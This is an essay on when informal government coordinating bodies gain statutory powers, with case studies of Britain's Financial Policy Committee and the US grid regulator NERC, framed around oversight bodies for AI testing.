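# When Informal Coordinating Bodies Gain Real Authority, and What Past Cases Suggest for AI Oversight

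## What an informal coordinating body is and what counts as real authority

An informal coordinating body is a committee, forum, network or unit that brings officials or agencies together and has no legal powers of its own. Governments set up such bodies when a problem falls between several ministries or countries and nobody is ready to write a law about it. They can last from a few months to decades, and a few become regulators that can fine a company or stop what it is doing. That change now matters for two AI testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, CAISI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI cannot compel firms to share their models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that CAISI began with companies that voluntarily agreed to share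 details of their models.

Informal coordinating bodies have no official definition. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, put the number of arrangements among US federal agencies in the hundreds in *Federal Interagency Coordinative Mechanisms* (2002), and noted that their capabilities, resources and powers differ. Its later study, *Interagency Collaborative Arrangements and Activities* (2011), found no law or executive order that defines terms such as "collaboration" and "coordination" across government, so it supplied working definitions. Collaboration is voluntary work among rough equals, while coordination means that a lead agency directs the others. Despite its name, an informal coordinating body is closer to collaboration in this sense. The study's example of collaboration is a 2010 cybersecurity agreement in which the Defense Department and the Department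 of Homeland Security each promised staff, equipment and facilities, and neither gained authority over the other. The Secret Service, by contrast, leads other agencies at major security events.

For bodies that link states, Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, give a stricter definition. Three or more states must take part at a high level, share explicit expectations without a formal treaty, and meet repeatedly without a secretariat. The Missile Technology Control Regime fits this definition. Its 35 members follow a common export policy for a detailed list of items, though none is legally obliged to. Vabulas and Snidal leave out networks of lower-level officials, who cannot make political commitments for their states. The wider term "informal coordinating body" includes those networks, along with domestic committees and units that have staff but no powers. Even the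 strict definition requires judgement in borderline cases, of which Vabulas and Snidal list 235.

### Why governments choose the form

Governments can set up an informal coordinating body quickly. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its veto paralysed the United Nations Security Council. *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*, by Biedermann and Stephen, describes how governments had formed the Ukraine Defence Contact Group by April, and how it came to comprise 57 states and the European Union. A treaty organisation would have needed a negotiated text and then ratification in each country.

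Members also keep their independence. In the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, each state decides case by case whether to join an exercise. Vabulas and Snidal add that states can rewrite a memorandum when circumstances change, without reopening a treaty, and can speak frankly because they seldom have to record votes or leave a paper trail. These advantages have made the form popular. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, count a rise from 27 informal intergovernmental organisations in 1990 to more than 140, while formal ones grew only from 320 to 340.

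Within one country, the pressure to coordinate comes largely from how legislatures assign work. The average US law delegates tasks to almost three executive agencies, according to figures cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, and agencies do most of their joint policymaking voluntarily, without instruction from Congress or the president. Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that merging agencies would not remove the problem because overlapping mandates are so common and persistent.

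Informality has drawbacks. When nobody is in charge, some members may contribute little or nothing, which the Congressional Research Service warns can put the whole enterprise at risk. A body without its own bureaucracy also has no staff with a strong interest in defending it, so dissatisfied members can easily abandon it. Members who joined because they could stay independent have a reason to resist later proposals to let the body give orders.

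### Existing in law and having power under it

Four legal terms recur in the cases. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. An executive order is a written instruction from a president to the executive branch, based on powers the constitution or a statute already gives the president. Delegated legislation is a set of binding rules that a minister or agency makes under a power granted by statute. Soft law means written commitments and standards without legal force, such as the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities between the White House and leading AI companies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes that commitment as a path towards self-regulation.

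Most informal bodies begin by executive creation, meaning that a government sets them up by order or decision without a vote in the legislature, and the next government can usually close them the same way. Legislation can give a body a firmer basis, but people often confuse statutory footing with statutory powers. A body has statutory footing when legislation sets out its existence and tasks, and statutory powers when the law lets it demand information, make binding rules, punish, or stop an activity.

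Congress created the US Homeland Security Council in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, but companies don't have to follow its recommendations. Its members are the president, the vice president and several cabinet members. The council assesses risks, reviews policy and makes recommendations to the president, tasks that the Congressional Research Service calls largely advisory.

A statutory basis still matters because abolishing a body that has one normally takes another statute, though a hostile government can leave it without money or a director. A statutory basis may also weaken executive control. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that when Congress writes coordination into law, ordinary executive agencies can acquire some of the insulation from the president that independent commissions have. A minister who wants close control over a unit therefore has a reason to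 oppose putting it in statute, even if the law gives it no powers.

### A six-step scale of authority

Authority comes in degrees, and a simple scale shows roughly how far a body has moved so that cases can be compared. Steps 4 to 6 are the statutory powers.

| Step | What the body has | What changes for a firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It meets | Nothing, unless a member uses its own powers |
| 2 | Its own staff and money | It may receive requests and offers of help, and can refuse |
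| 3 | Existence in law | It can still refuse |
| 4 | Power to demand information | It must answer |
| 5 | Power to make binding rules | It must change what it does |
| 6 | Power to punish or stop | It pays a fine, or ceases the activity |

The Delivery Drone Forum, an invented example, reaches step 1 when officials from the aviation authority, the police and the health ministry begin to meet each month after several near misses over a city. It reaches step 2 when the transport minister gives it eight engineers and a small budget, and it begins testing drones lent by manufacturers. Two years later it reaches step 3, when parliament passes an act that names the forum and requires it to "advise on drone safety".

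Suppose one manufacturer's drones start crashing and the forum asks for the flight logs, but the manufacturer refuses. The forum can publish a complaint, or the engineers can guess at the fault from the wreckage, but the act gives them no power to demand the logs. If parliament amends the act to make operators hand over logs within fourteen days or face a court, the forum reaches step 4. The power to set a maximum weight for flights over schools would bring it to step 5, and the power to ground the fleet would bring it to step 6.

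The aviation authority, a member of the forum, could perhaps have grounded the drones all along under its own legislation, but that would not raise the forum's score. The scale measures what the forum itself can do, because a member may decline to use its powers when other members ask. Cases where the forum's advice reliably leads a member to act are important, but they count as influence, which the scale does not measure.

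Real bodies also skip steps. Vabulas and Snidal mention the Asia-Pacific Group, which has a secretariat but no treaty (step 2 without step 3), and the Euro-Group, which has had a treaty basis since 2009 but no secretariat (step 3 without step 2). It is better to describe what such bodies have than to assign them a single number. Step 4 also needs care, because a duty to answer means little unless a court or regulator will act against a firm that stays silent.

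### Six possible outcomes

Conversion happens when an informal body, or its direct successor, receives statutory powers that put it at step 4 or higher on the scale. Successors count because governments often close a committee and give its work to a new agency, which a count of surviving committees would miss. The Delivery Drone Forum's act of parliament does not count as a conversion.

A body has influence without a statute when it stays below step 4 but still changes what governments or firms do. For example, insurers might refuse to cover any drone that the forum had not tested, which would lead manufacturers to seek testing. Among states, *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024) describes a version in which governments decide together through informal organisations without creating legal obligations or handing authority to anyone. A body has stalled when it goes on meeting but gains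 no powers and changes little. Closure is easier to recognise, because the body ends and no successor takes over its work. It is much harder to tell a stall from influence without a statute, because the statutes look the same in both cases. The difference is whether anyone behaves differently because the body exists.

Capture needs a more careful definition, because people use the word for almost any regulator that disappoints them. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define it as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy shifted towards the industry, and provide evidence that the industry sought the shift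 and plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule proves little, because every regulation moves money around and so benefits someone.

Carpenter and Moss's reading of a famous letter shows how strict their test for capture is. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, since the commission it had created "is, or can be made, of great use to the railroads". Critics have long quoted this as proof that the commission was captured. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter records only what one interested observer predicted, and that evidence of what the commission then did has to come from elsewhere. They accept that this test will miss some real cases. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation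 or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves some.

Capture in this sense applies to a regulator. When an industry's lobbying keeps a committee from getting powers in the first place, the outcome is a stall that the industry helped cause.

Under political control, elected officials or their staff direct a body's technical judgements, whether or not any company is involved. From outside, this can be hard to tell apart from capture by industry. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and some critics fear that the body's findings could be softened in deference to the technology industry. If politicians softened the findings on their own initiative, that would be political control, and it would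 be capture only if the industry's own efforts had brought it about.

These outcomes can follow one another. A converted body may later be captured or come under political control, and a stalled one may revive after a disaster.

### Five candidate conditions for conversion

Five conditions might explain why some bodies move from step 3 or below to step 4 while others with similar tasks never do, and all five seem plausible enough to test.

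1. **A visible failure that people blame on missing powers.** The blame matters as much as the failure. The Congressional Research Service lists the attacks of September 2001 and the Gulf Coast hurricanes of 2005 among the reasons for the growth of joint arrangements between agencies, so a disaster can just as well produce more committees. A legislature has reason to grant powers if it concludes that officials saw the danger and could not act. If it concludes that they failed to talk to each other, another forum is the natural remedy.

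2. **A draft law and a sponsor, both ready.** A sponsor is the minister, legislator or institution that carries the law. Attention after a failure fades, and drafting takes time, so a text that already exists has an advantage. Representative Jay Obernolte has taken the sponsor's part for CAISSI's statutory footing, with a bill that a House panel advanced in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

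3. **An institution that gains from conversion.** An informal body can rarely campaign for itself, and its members may prefer to keep their independence. Somebody else has to want the change: a ministry that would oversee the new agency, perhaps, or a parliament that would get to question its head.

4. **Expert staff with a reputation.** Lawmakers need somewhere to put new powers, and a unit that already employs respected specialists is a safer choice than an empty office. This condition could also work the other way. If firms cooperate because they respect the staff, a minister may see no need for a law.

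5. **A point at which a government can make firms comply.** Examples are a licence, an approval that a merger needs, or a connection to a network. A regulator that controls such a point can withhold something that the firm must have. Without one, it may have to find the firm first, and perhaps pursue it through another country's courts.

All five conditions are easy to confirm in hindsight, because almost any new regulator was preceded by some mishap and has a politician who claims credit for creating it. The informative cases are bodies that met most of the conditions and still gained no powers, and bodies that gained powers while meeting hardly any. A condition that is as common among bodies that stalled or closed as among those that gained powers doesn't explain the difference, even if the bodies that gained powers feature it prominently in their own histories.

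## How often informal bodies gain powers, and why the count is hard

Nobody appears to have measured what share of informal coordinating bodies gain statutory powers. The closest figure is from Vabulas and Snidal, according to whom 15 of the 149 informal intergovernmental organisations set up since 1815 had acquired a treaty by 2017, or about one in ten. The share that reached step 4 on the scale is probably lower, because a treaty can create an organisation without letting it compel anyone. For committees and units inside one country, researchers have mostly measured how long agencies last, but a committee can meet for fifty years without gaining the power to demand documents.

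### Why today's regulators make a misleading sample

Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments set up 100 informal bodies over several decades. Ten gain powers, 40 go on meeting without them, and 50 disappear, so the true conversion rate is 10 per cent. A researcher who traces the origins of today's regulators will find only the 10 that gained powers, and so arrive at a rate of 100 per cent. A researcher who lists every body that still exists will find 50 and arrive at a rate of 20 per cent.

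The distortion gets worse when we ask why bodies gain powers. Suppose also that 56 of the 100 bodies worked in fields where a visible failure occurred, such as a bank collapse or a blackout.

| Outcome (invented numbers) | Bodies | After a visible failure | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Still meeting, no powers | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Vanished | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 44 |

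On the full list, 56 bodies had a failure, of which 8 became regulators and 40 closed. A failure tripled the chance of conversion, from about 5 per cent to 14 per cent, but closure after a failure was still five times as likely as conversion. The researcher who studies only the 10 regulators sees that eight of them followed a failure and concludes that failures produce regulators. The list of surviving bodies seems to confirm this, since 8 of the 16 that had a failure converted, against 2 of the 34 that did not. Neither researcher could have discovered how often failure ended in closure, because the closed bodies are on neither list.

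Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, lists large visible failures among the reasons for terminating US agencies, along with cost-cutting, competition for budgets and policies that politicians oppose. So the first candidate condition, a failure that people blame on missing powers, can't be tested on regulators alone.

### Informal organisations of states

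Vabulas and Snidal started from the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, which lists non-profit international bodies of every kind, and kept those that met their definition. They then searched other lists, followed references from one organisation to the next and asked experts. Their results by 2017 roughly fit the six-step scale.

| Fate by 2017 | Number | Nearest step |
|---|---|---|
| Still purely informal | 94 | 1 |
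| Added a permanent secretariat | 21 | 2 |
| Adopted a treaty | 4 | 3 |
| Did both | 11 | 3, with staff |
| Died without replacement | 19 | None |

The 11 that did both, which Vabulas and Snidal call full formalisation, include the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the conference that became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. In all, 36 bodies, or 24 per cent of the total, formalised in some way. That is not a measure of how often informal bodies gain powers, because the categories describe legal form.

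Full formalisation took more than 20 years on average, but one extreme case inflates that figure. The Inter-American System of States took 122 years to become the Organization of American States, which alone adds about 11 years to the average across the 11 cases, so the usual wait was probably much shorter. The 94 bodies that remain informal are on average 19 years old, and some may formalise later (statisticians call such cases right-censored).

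Only 13 per cent of the informal organisations had died, whereas *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that more than a third of the formal intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had. But the informal ones are generally younger and have had less time to fail. The share also depends on the definition of death. Vabulas and Snidal treat a body as dead after ten years without activity, and a five-year test raises the share to 18 per cent. When one informal group replaced another, they filed both under the newer name, so the older group doesn't appear as a death.

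Missing bodies are a bigger problem. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that their sources favour organisations that are well established, have many members, come from developed countries or have a strong presence on the internet. A group that met three times in 1985 and then lapsed would probably have left few records. If most of the missing groups lapsed like this, the true death rate is higher than 13 per cent and the share that gained a treaty is lower than one in ten. The exclusion of lower-level networks also matters, because most of the bodies that later became regulators were more like these networks.

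### European networks of regulators

Those lower-level networks are common in the European Union, where governments gave powers to both EU institutions and independent regulators at home. Coen and Thatcher's *Network governance and multi-level delegation* describes how pressure then grew to give networks of regulators the job of coordinating, as policymakers at both levels tried to harmonise the single market.

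Levi-Faur distinguishes three developments in *Regulatory networks and regulatory agencification* (2011). In some fields an agency replaces the network. In others, agencies compete with networks, and often create, employ and control them. Networks can also strengthen an agency, which then works through them. These categories don't give a rate, but they show why a simple tally of networks and agencies would mislead. Replacement counts as a conversion only if the new agency reaches step 4. A network under an agency's control would count as a survivor, although it has lost its independence and gained no powers of its own.

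The total number of networks is also uncertain. EU legislation established some, the European Commission helped start others, and some act independently of the Commission. Counting only the networks named in legislation gives a short, reliable list, but every network on it has already reached step 3.

### American agencies and the meaning of death

In the United States the debate about agency survival goes back to Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which compared the agencies inside executive departments in 1923 and in 1973. About 15 per cent of those on the 1923 list had gone by 1973. Kaufman also counted 27 terminations among 421 agencies, or 6 per cent. This rate is lower because the 421 include agencies founded after 1923, which were counted only if they still existed in 1973. An agency that opened in 1935 and closed in 1945 is on neither list. Boin, Kuipers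 and Steenbergen (2010) point out in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that Kaufman admitted the selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity".

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, instead started with agencies when they were created. Lewis took 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from the *United States Government Manual*, the federal government's own directory, and followed each one year by year. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. That is 59 per cent, which matches the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, but the figure in Lewis's article is 62 per cent.

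Lewis also compared agencies that Congress created by statute with agencies that the executive created. Statutory agencies had about half the hazard rate, which is the probability that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Kaufman had found no difference. Halving the yearly risk reduces the share of agencies that end over several years by less than half. For example, if the yearly risk were 8 per cent for executive creations and 4 per cent for statutory agencies (invented figures), 57 per cent of executive creations and 34 per cent of statutory agencies would have ended after ten years.

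Lewis gives two reasons for the gap. Closing a statutory agency takes legislation, and such an agency can more easily win support on the congressional committees that oversee and fund it. The hazard of closure was also about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. Lewis also reports in a 2004 article that agencies with more protection from the president, such as fixed terms for their heads, last longer. A statute probably gives less protection in Britain, where a new parliamentary majority can change the law more easily than a new US president can.

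Evidence from the 1930s is less clear. Boin and colleagues studied 63 organisations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007. The eight created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, against 31.3 years for the rest. The gap was no longer statistically significant after they allowed for other differences, such as the kind of work each body did. Their estimates still point to a higher risk of ending for bodies created by order, but eight cases are too few to be sure. Eight bodies that Roosevelt's government set up to relieve poverty and unemployment lasted only 8.1 years on average, probably because the emergency passed. If governments tend to use orders to create bodies for temporary jobs, the temporary work explains part of those bodies' shorter average lifespan.

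Bodies created by executive action in the United States probably do end sooner, because Lewis's sample is far larger and the New Deal averages point the same way. Carpenter and Lewis found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that the risk of termination for agencies created between 1946 and 1997 peaked about five years after they started. If the pattern holds for so small a unit, the risk for the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which dates from 2023, would peak around 2028.

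Lewis's data are a poor guide to conversion for two reasons. Lewis excluded purely advisory agencies, which removes most of the bodies at steps 1 to 3. Lewis also counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions had all changed, even where staff and some of the work carried on. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues explain in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?* that Kaufman, by contrast, recorded a death only when the boundaries around a group of people had disappeared.

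Under Lewis's rule, a small unit that became a regulator with a new name, location and tasks would be recorded as one terminated agency and one new one. Lewis counted the National Archives and Records Service as a new agency in 1949 because it had a new name, location and responsibilities, although it kept much of the character of an older archives body. The Social Security Administration became independent in 1994 and took on some new responsibilities, but it does not appear as a new agency because it kept its name. Some of the 251 terminations could therefore be conversions, and other conversions could be missing from the data, so the total does not show how many occurred.

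### What a fair sample would need

A fair sample would include every informal body that governments created in a chosen period, even those that disappeared after a few meetings, and would use lists drawn up at the time. Researchers would follow each body to a fixed date, record any successor that took over its work, and read the statutes to find its step on the scale in each year. They would also check every case for visible failures, draft laws and the other candidate conditions, including cases where the body gained no powers. Ideally, the people recording the conditions would not know how each case ended.

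The sample would also have to be large. If one body in ten converts, a list of 100 yields about ten conversions, which is very few for separating the effects of five conditions. But a long list mixes very different bodies, and some scholars prefer to treat each case as unique. *The importance of rational institutionalism in the analysis*, a 2023 reply to such an approach, argues that informal intergovernmental organisations share enough properties to be studied together, and that only comparison can show what is unique about one of them. This argument is sound, but it does not justify pooling a summit of presidents with a working group of engineers.

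No one seems to have built such a sample. Vabulas and Snidal come closest for states. *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, also published in 2023, has newer data on which of 195 countries belonged to which informal organisations in each year. It counts an organisation as informal if its founding document was not binding, and by that test a third of the international organisations now operating are informal. Yearly membership data could show whether groups grow before they formalise, but not whether a group can compel anyone.

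For one country, the *United States Government Manual* may provide a usable starting list. Its separate section for boards, commissions and committees includes most of the advisory bodies that Lewis excluded. Old editions would give names recorded before anyone knew which bodies would last. The list would still miss programmes and offices too small for the manual, and someone would have to trace each body's powers through decades of legislation.

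## A visible failure prompts a law: British financial stability and the US power grid

Nobody has a full list of informal bodies, so the best available way to test whether failures lead to powers is to follow a few cases closely, including failures that led to no powers. Britain's Financial Policy Committee, which can give orders to the regulators that supervise banks, received its powers in 2013 after a banking crisis. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces standards for the US power grid, received its powers after a 2003 blackout. Both replaced arrangements that could not compel anyone. In both countries, politicians or companies had responded to an earlier serious failure with a remedy that included no powers.

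### Three British authorities and a memorandum

In May 1997 Britain's new Labour government announced that it would move bank supervision from the Bank of England to a new regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The Bank kept a general responsibility for the stability of the financial system, and the Treasury handled legislation and public money. The three authorities signed a memorandum of understanding, which had no legal force, and set up a Standing Committee to coordinate their work. Its formal members were the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), the Governor of the Bank and the chairman of the FSA. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, their deputies would normally attend the monthly meetings.

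The updated *Memorandum of Understanding* (2006) between HM Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA) set out what would happen if a bank got into serious trouble. The Bank and the FSA would each assess the danger separately and report to the Treasury, the heads of the three institutions would meet, and the Chancellor would decide whether to authorise a rescue. Until then, the Treasury was to stay out of the other two authorities' operations, and they would decide whether a problem was serious enough to report to the Treasury. The Standing Committee is at step 1 of the scale because, unlike the FSA, it had no statutory powers over banks.

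When the authorities announced the new text in 2006, they called the framework "robust and effective" (Bank of England, *Memorandum of Understanding for Financial Stability*, 2006), even though an exercise they held in 2004 had exposed gaps in the law (UK Parliament, *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock*, 2009).

### The run on Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets, and from August 2007 it could no longer borrow enough. At 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September, the BBC reported that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Officials finished the terms overnight and did not announce them until 7 am the next day. Long queues formed outside branches, and customers withdrew just over £4.6 billion over a few days, according to the National Audit Office (2009). The run ended after the government guaranteed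 the deposits.

In January 2008, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the Treasury, published its findings in *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*. The report mainly blamed Northern Rock's directors, but it also found three official failings. The FSA had supervised the bank badly, although it had the powers to do better. The authorities took days over a rescue that should have taken hours, and their deputies had not planned for a guarantee. The law also had no special procedure for winding up a failing bank while protecting its depositors. Only this last failing was a lack of powers. The MPs concluded that the tripartite arrangements lacked "a clear leadership structure", but advised against dismantling them.

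Alistair Darling, then Chancellor, also resisted. He told MPs that autumn that it would take "a great deal" to justify merging the responsibilities of the Bank and the FSA, as quoted in The Independent's *Darling admits regulators must be more alert after Rock crisis*. But he wrote in his later memoir, "I could not in practice order the Bank to do what I wanted." George Osborne, the next Chancellor, read that passage to the Commons in February 2012, as transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services Bill Debate* (2012).

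In the same speech Osborne claimed that the tripartite committee "did not meet once in an entire decade". That is misleading, because the memorandum provided for monthly meetings of deputies. A speaker in an earlier Commons exchange, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Tyrie* (2011), was more careful, saying that the principals had never met in person before Darling became Chancellor, "or perhaps only once". Even if they had met once, the three people who could commit their institutions had almost no practice in making decisions together.

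### Two remedies for the same crisis

In 2008 the banking crisis spread far beyond Northern Rock, and the government had to rescue much larger banks. The Banking Act 2009 then gave the Bank of England a statutory objective of contributing to financial stability and new powers over failing banks. Mervyn King, the Governor, complained that the Bank had no means of acting before a bank failed. He compared it to a church whose congregation ignores the preaching, and said it could do no more than "issue sermons or organise burials". The complaint appears in the Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009).

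Labour responded in a White Paper of July 2009 by proposing to replace the Standing Committee with a Council for Financial Stability. The council would have had a statutory basis, published terms of reference and published minutes, but the same three members. It would have reached step 3 on the scale. The Treasury Committee called the change "largely cosmetic". It complained that nobody used to have formal responsibility for stability and that now five bodies did, counting the council. It said the question to ask of any new system was "Who gets fired?" when the next crisis came.

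But the MPs did not propose a stronger body either. They wanted agreement first on the tools for macroprudential regulation, which means regulating risks to the financial system as a whole rather than to individual firms. King, Darling and the FSA's chairman took the same view. So nearly two years after the run there was still no draft law for a regulator with such powers.

The general election of May 2010 changed that. Six weeks later, the new Chancellor, George Osborne, announced the end of the tripartite system. "No one knew who was in charge", he told an audience of bankers (*Speech by the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Rt Hon George Osborne MP*). He planned to break up the FSA, move the supervision of banks to a subsidiary of the Bank of England, and create a Financial Policy Committee at the Bank to watch over the whole financial system. The Conservatives had voted against the tripartite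 system when Labour created it, and had worked on an alternative in opposition.

Opponents were not convinced. One MP, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 16th June 2010* (2010), predicted "a dog's breakfast of a regulatory system" in which, once again, nobody would know who was in charge. Ed Balls, a former Treasury adviser who had helped design the tripartite system, pointed out that Barings, the Bank of Credit and Commerce International and Johnson Matthey had all run into scandal under the Bank of England's supervision. He also read out Osborne's earlier complaints about burdensome regulation. Osborne replied that the scandals were failures at individual firms and had not shaken the whole system.

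Balls had the stronger argument about who should supervise individual banks, since neither arrangement had a clean record. But a House of Lords committee had shared the Conservatives' concern about the gap in responsibility for the whole system. Its report, *Banking Supervision and Regulation*, had found that the three roles were poorly defined and that British authorities had paid too little attention to risks across the system.

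### The Financial Policy Committee before and after its statute

The government did not wait for Parliament. It set up an interim Financial Policy Committee in 2011 by executive creation, and the interim committee made 25 recommendations before the law took effect. It also helped to choose the powers of its successor. In March 2012, according to CLMR's *UK Financial Policy Committee Statement on Macro-Prudential Powers*, it advised the Treasury to begin with three tools:

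- a countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones;
- sectoral capital requirements, which make banks hold more capital against lending to a risky sector such as commercial property;
- a leverage ratio, which limits a bank's total assets relative to its capital, however safe the assets look.

The government planned to grant the first two powers at the outset, as the Bank of England explained in *The FPC powers to supplement capital requirements* (January 2013). Powers over the leverage ratio and mortgage lending to owner-occupiers followed in 2015, and Parliament later extended the mortgage power to buy-to-let lending. The Financial Services Act 2012 amended an older act to create the statutory committee, which came into being on 1 April 2013 (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026*,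 2026).

The committee's two main powers are to give directions and make recommendations. A direction is a binding instruction to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks, or to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers and markets. The Treasury prescribes the tools that directions can cover, and Parliament approves them. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998* (1998), a direction cannot specify the means or the timetable for carrying it out. A recommendation can cover almost anything the two regulators do, except the treatment of a named firm, and the regulators must comply or explain why not. The committee can also make recommendations to other bodies, which have no statutory duty to answer.

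The committee therefore never gives orders to banks directly. It reaches step 5 indirectly, through regulators it can instruct, although it sets the countercyclical buffer rate itself every quarter. It cut that rate to zero when the Covid-19 pandemic hit.

The best-known use of the weaker power came in June 2014, when the committee recommended that lenders make no more than 15 per cent of their new residential mortgages at 4.5 times the borrower's income or above. The Prudential Regulation Authority responded with rules and the Financial Conduct Authority with guidance (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*, 2024). Under a looser policy that the two regulators settled in 2026, a single lender may exceed 15 per cent as long as the market as a whole stays consistent with that limit (FCA, *The Financial Policy Committee's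 recommendation on loan to income ratios*, 2026).

By September 2024 the committee had never used its powers of direction over sectoral capital or mortgage limits. For mortgages, it judged that stress tests, bank capital requirements and its existing recommendation were enough. Its recommendations probably work partly because the heads of both regulators sit on the committee and help to write them. The committee could also direct the regulators instead, at least for the tools that Parliament has approved. King's public warnings before 2013 had neither advantage.

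### Voluntary standards for the American grid

NERC grew out of an earlier blackout. On 9 November 1965 a protective relay tripped at a hydroelectric station in Ontario, and within minutes about 30 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States lost power. The Federal Power Commission, then the federal electricity regulator, recommended a national council to coordinate the utilities, and a bill introduced in 1967 would have given the federal government authority over reliability. Congress did not pass the bill, and in June 1968 twelve regional organisations of utilities founded the National Electric Reliability Council instead.

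The council brought together companies rather than officials, so it fits the definition of an informal coordinating body only loosely. Its standards, such as how much spare capacity to keep, were voluntary. Utilities had good reason to follow them because they share one network. When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines and can overload them, so one company's carelessness can cause blackouts for its neighbours. As regional monopolies, utilities could also usually pass the cost of precautions on to customers.

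That arrangement weakened in the 1990s, when Congress and federal regulators opened the wholesale power market to competition. Companies that had cooperated became rivals, and a utility that spent money on reliability could lose business to one that did not. After two large blackouts in the western states in the summer of 1996, a federal task force and a panel the council convened both concluded that voluntary standards were no longer adequate. The council asked for a law that would make it, or a body like it, a regulator under federal supervision. The Senate passed a reliability bill in June 2000, but the House did not, and later versions became part of larger energy bills that stalled over other disputes.

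On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The blackout began in Ohio, where high-voltage lines belonging to the utility FirstEnergy sagged into overgrown trees after a software fault had disabled the control room's alarms. A joint US–Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and others had violated the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Council, which had no power to penalize them. In April 2004, the task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory and punish violations.

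Even so, Congress took two years to pass the reliability provisions. In November 2003, three months after the blackout, an energy bill containing them fell three votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. Much of the opposition was to the bill's legal protection for makers of a petrol additive, which was unrelated to the grid. The reliability provisions became law in August 2005, when President George W. Bush signed the Energy Policy Act.

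The act told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the successor to the Federal Power Commission, to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC certified the council in July 2006, and it became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted, and those 83 became mandatory that June. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, a maximum that inflation adjustments have since raised above $1.5 million. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout in Florida the year before. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its security standards. FERC can review penalties, reject a standard or order NERC to draft one, but it cannot write the standards itself. NERC is at steps 5 and 6, with a government regulator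 above it.

### Is a crisis enough?

Both stories are usually told as cases of disaster leading to law. Setting the five failures side by side makes that harder to believe.

| Failure | Draft law | Main sponsor | Prevailing explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 blackout | Written afterwards | The federal regulator | Utilities coordinated poorly | Voluntary council, 1968 |
| 1996 western blackouts | Written afterwards | The council and senators | Voluntary rules do not suit a competitive market | Senate bill died, 2000 |
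| 2003 blackout | Ready beforehand | The council, then the leaders of the energy bill | Companies broke rules that nobody could enforce | Powers, 2005 |
| 2007 run, under Labour | Written afterwards | Darling | Poor judgement, unclear roles | Statutory council proposed, never created |
| Financial crisis, after 2010 | Written afterwards | Osborne | Nobody was responsible for the whole system | Powers, 2013 |

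The failures that led to nothing binding were also large and visible. The blackout of 1965 was smaller than that of 2003, but it still cut off 30 million people. The main difference was in how people explained the failures. In 1965 the lesson seemed to be that utilities should talk to each other more, and a council was a sensible answer. By 2004 the council had existed for 36 years, and the rules FirstEnergy broke were already written down, so another forum would have looked absurd.

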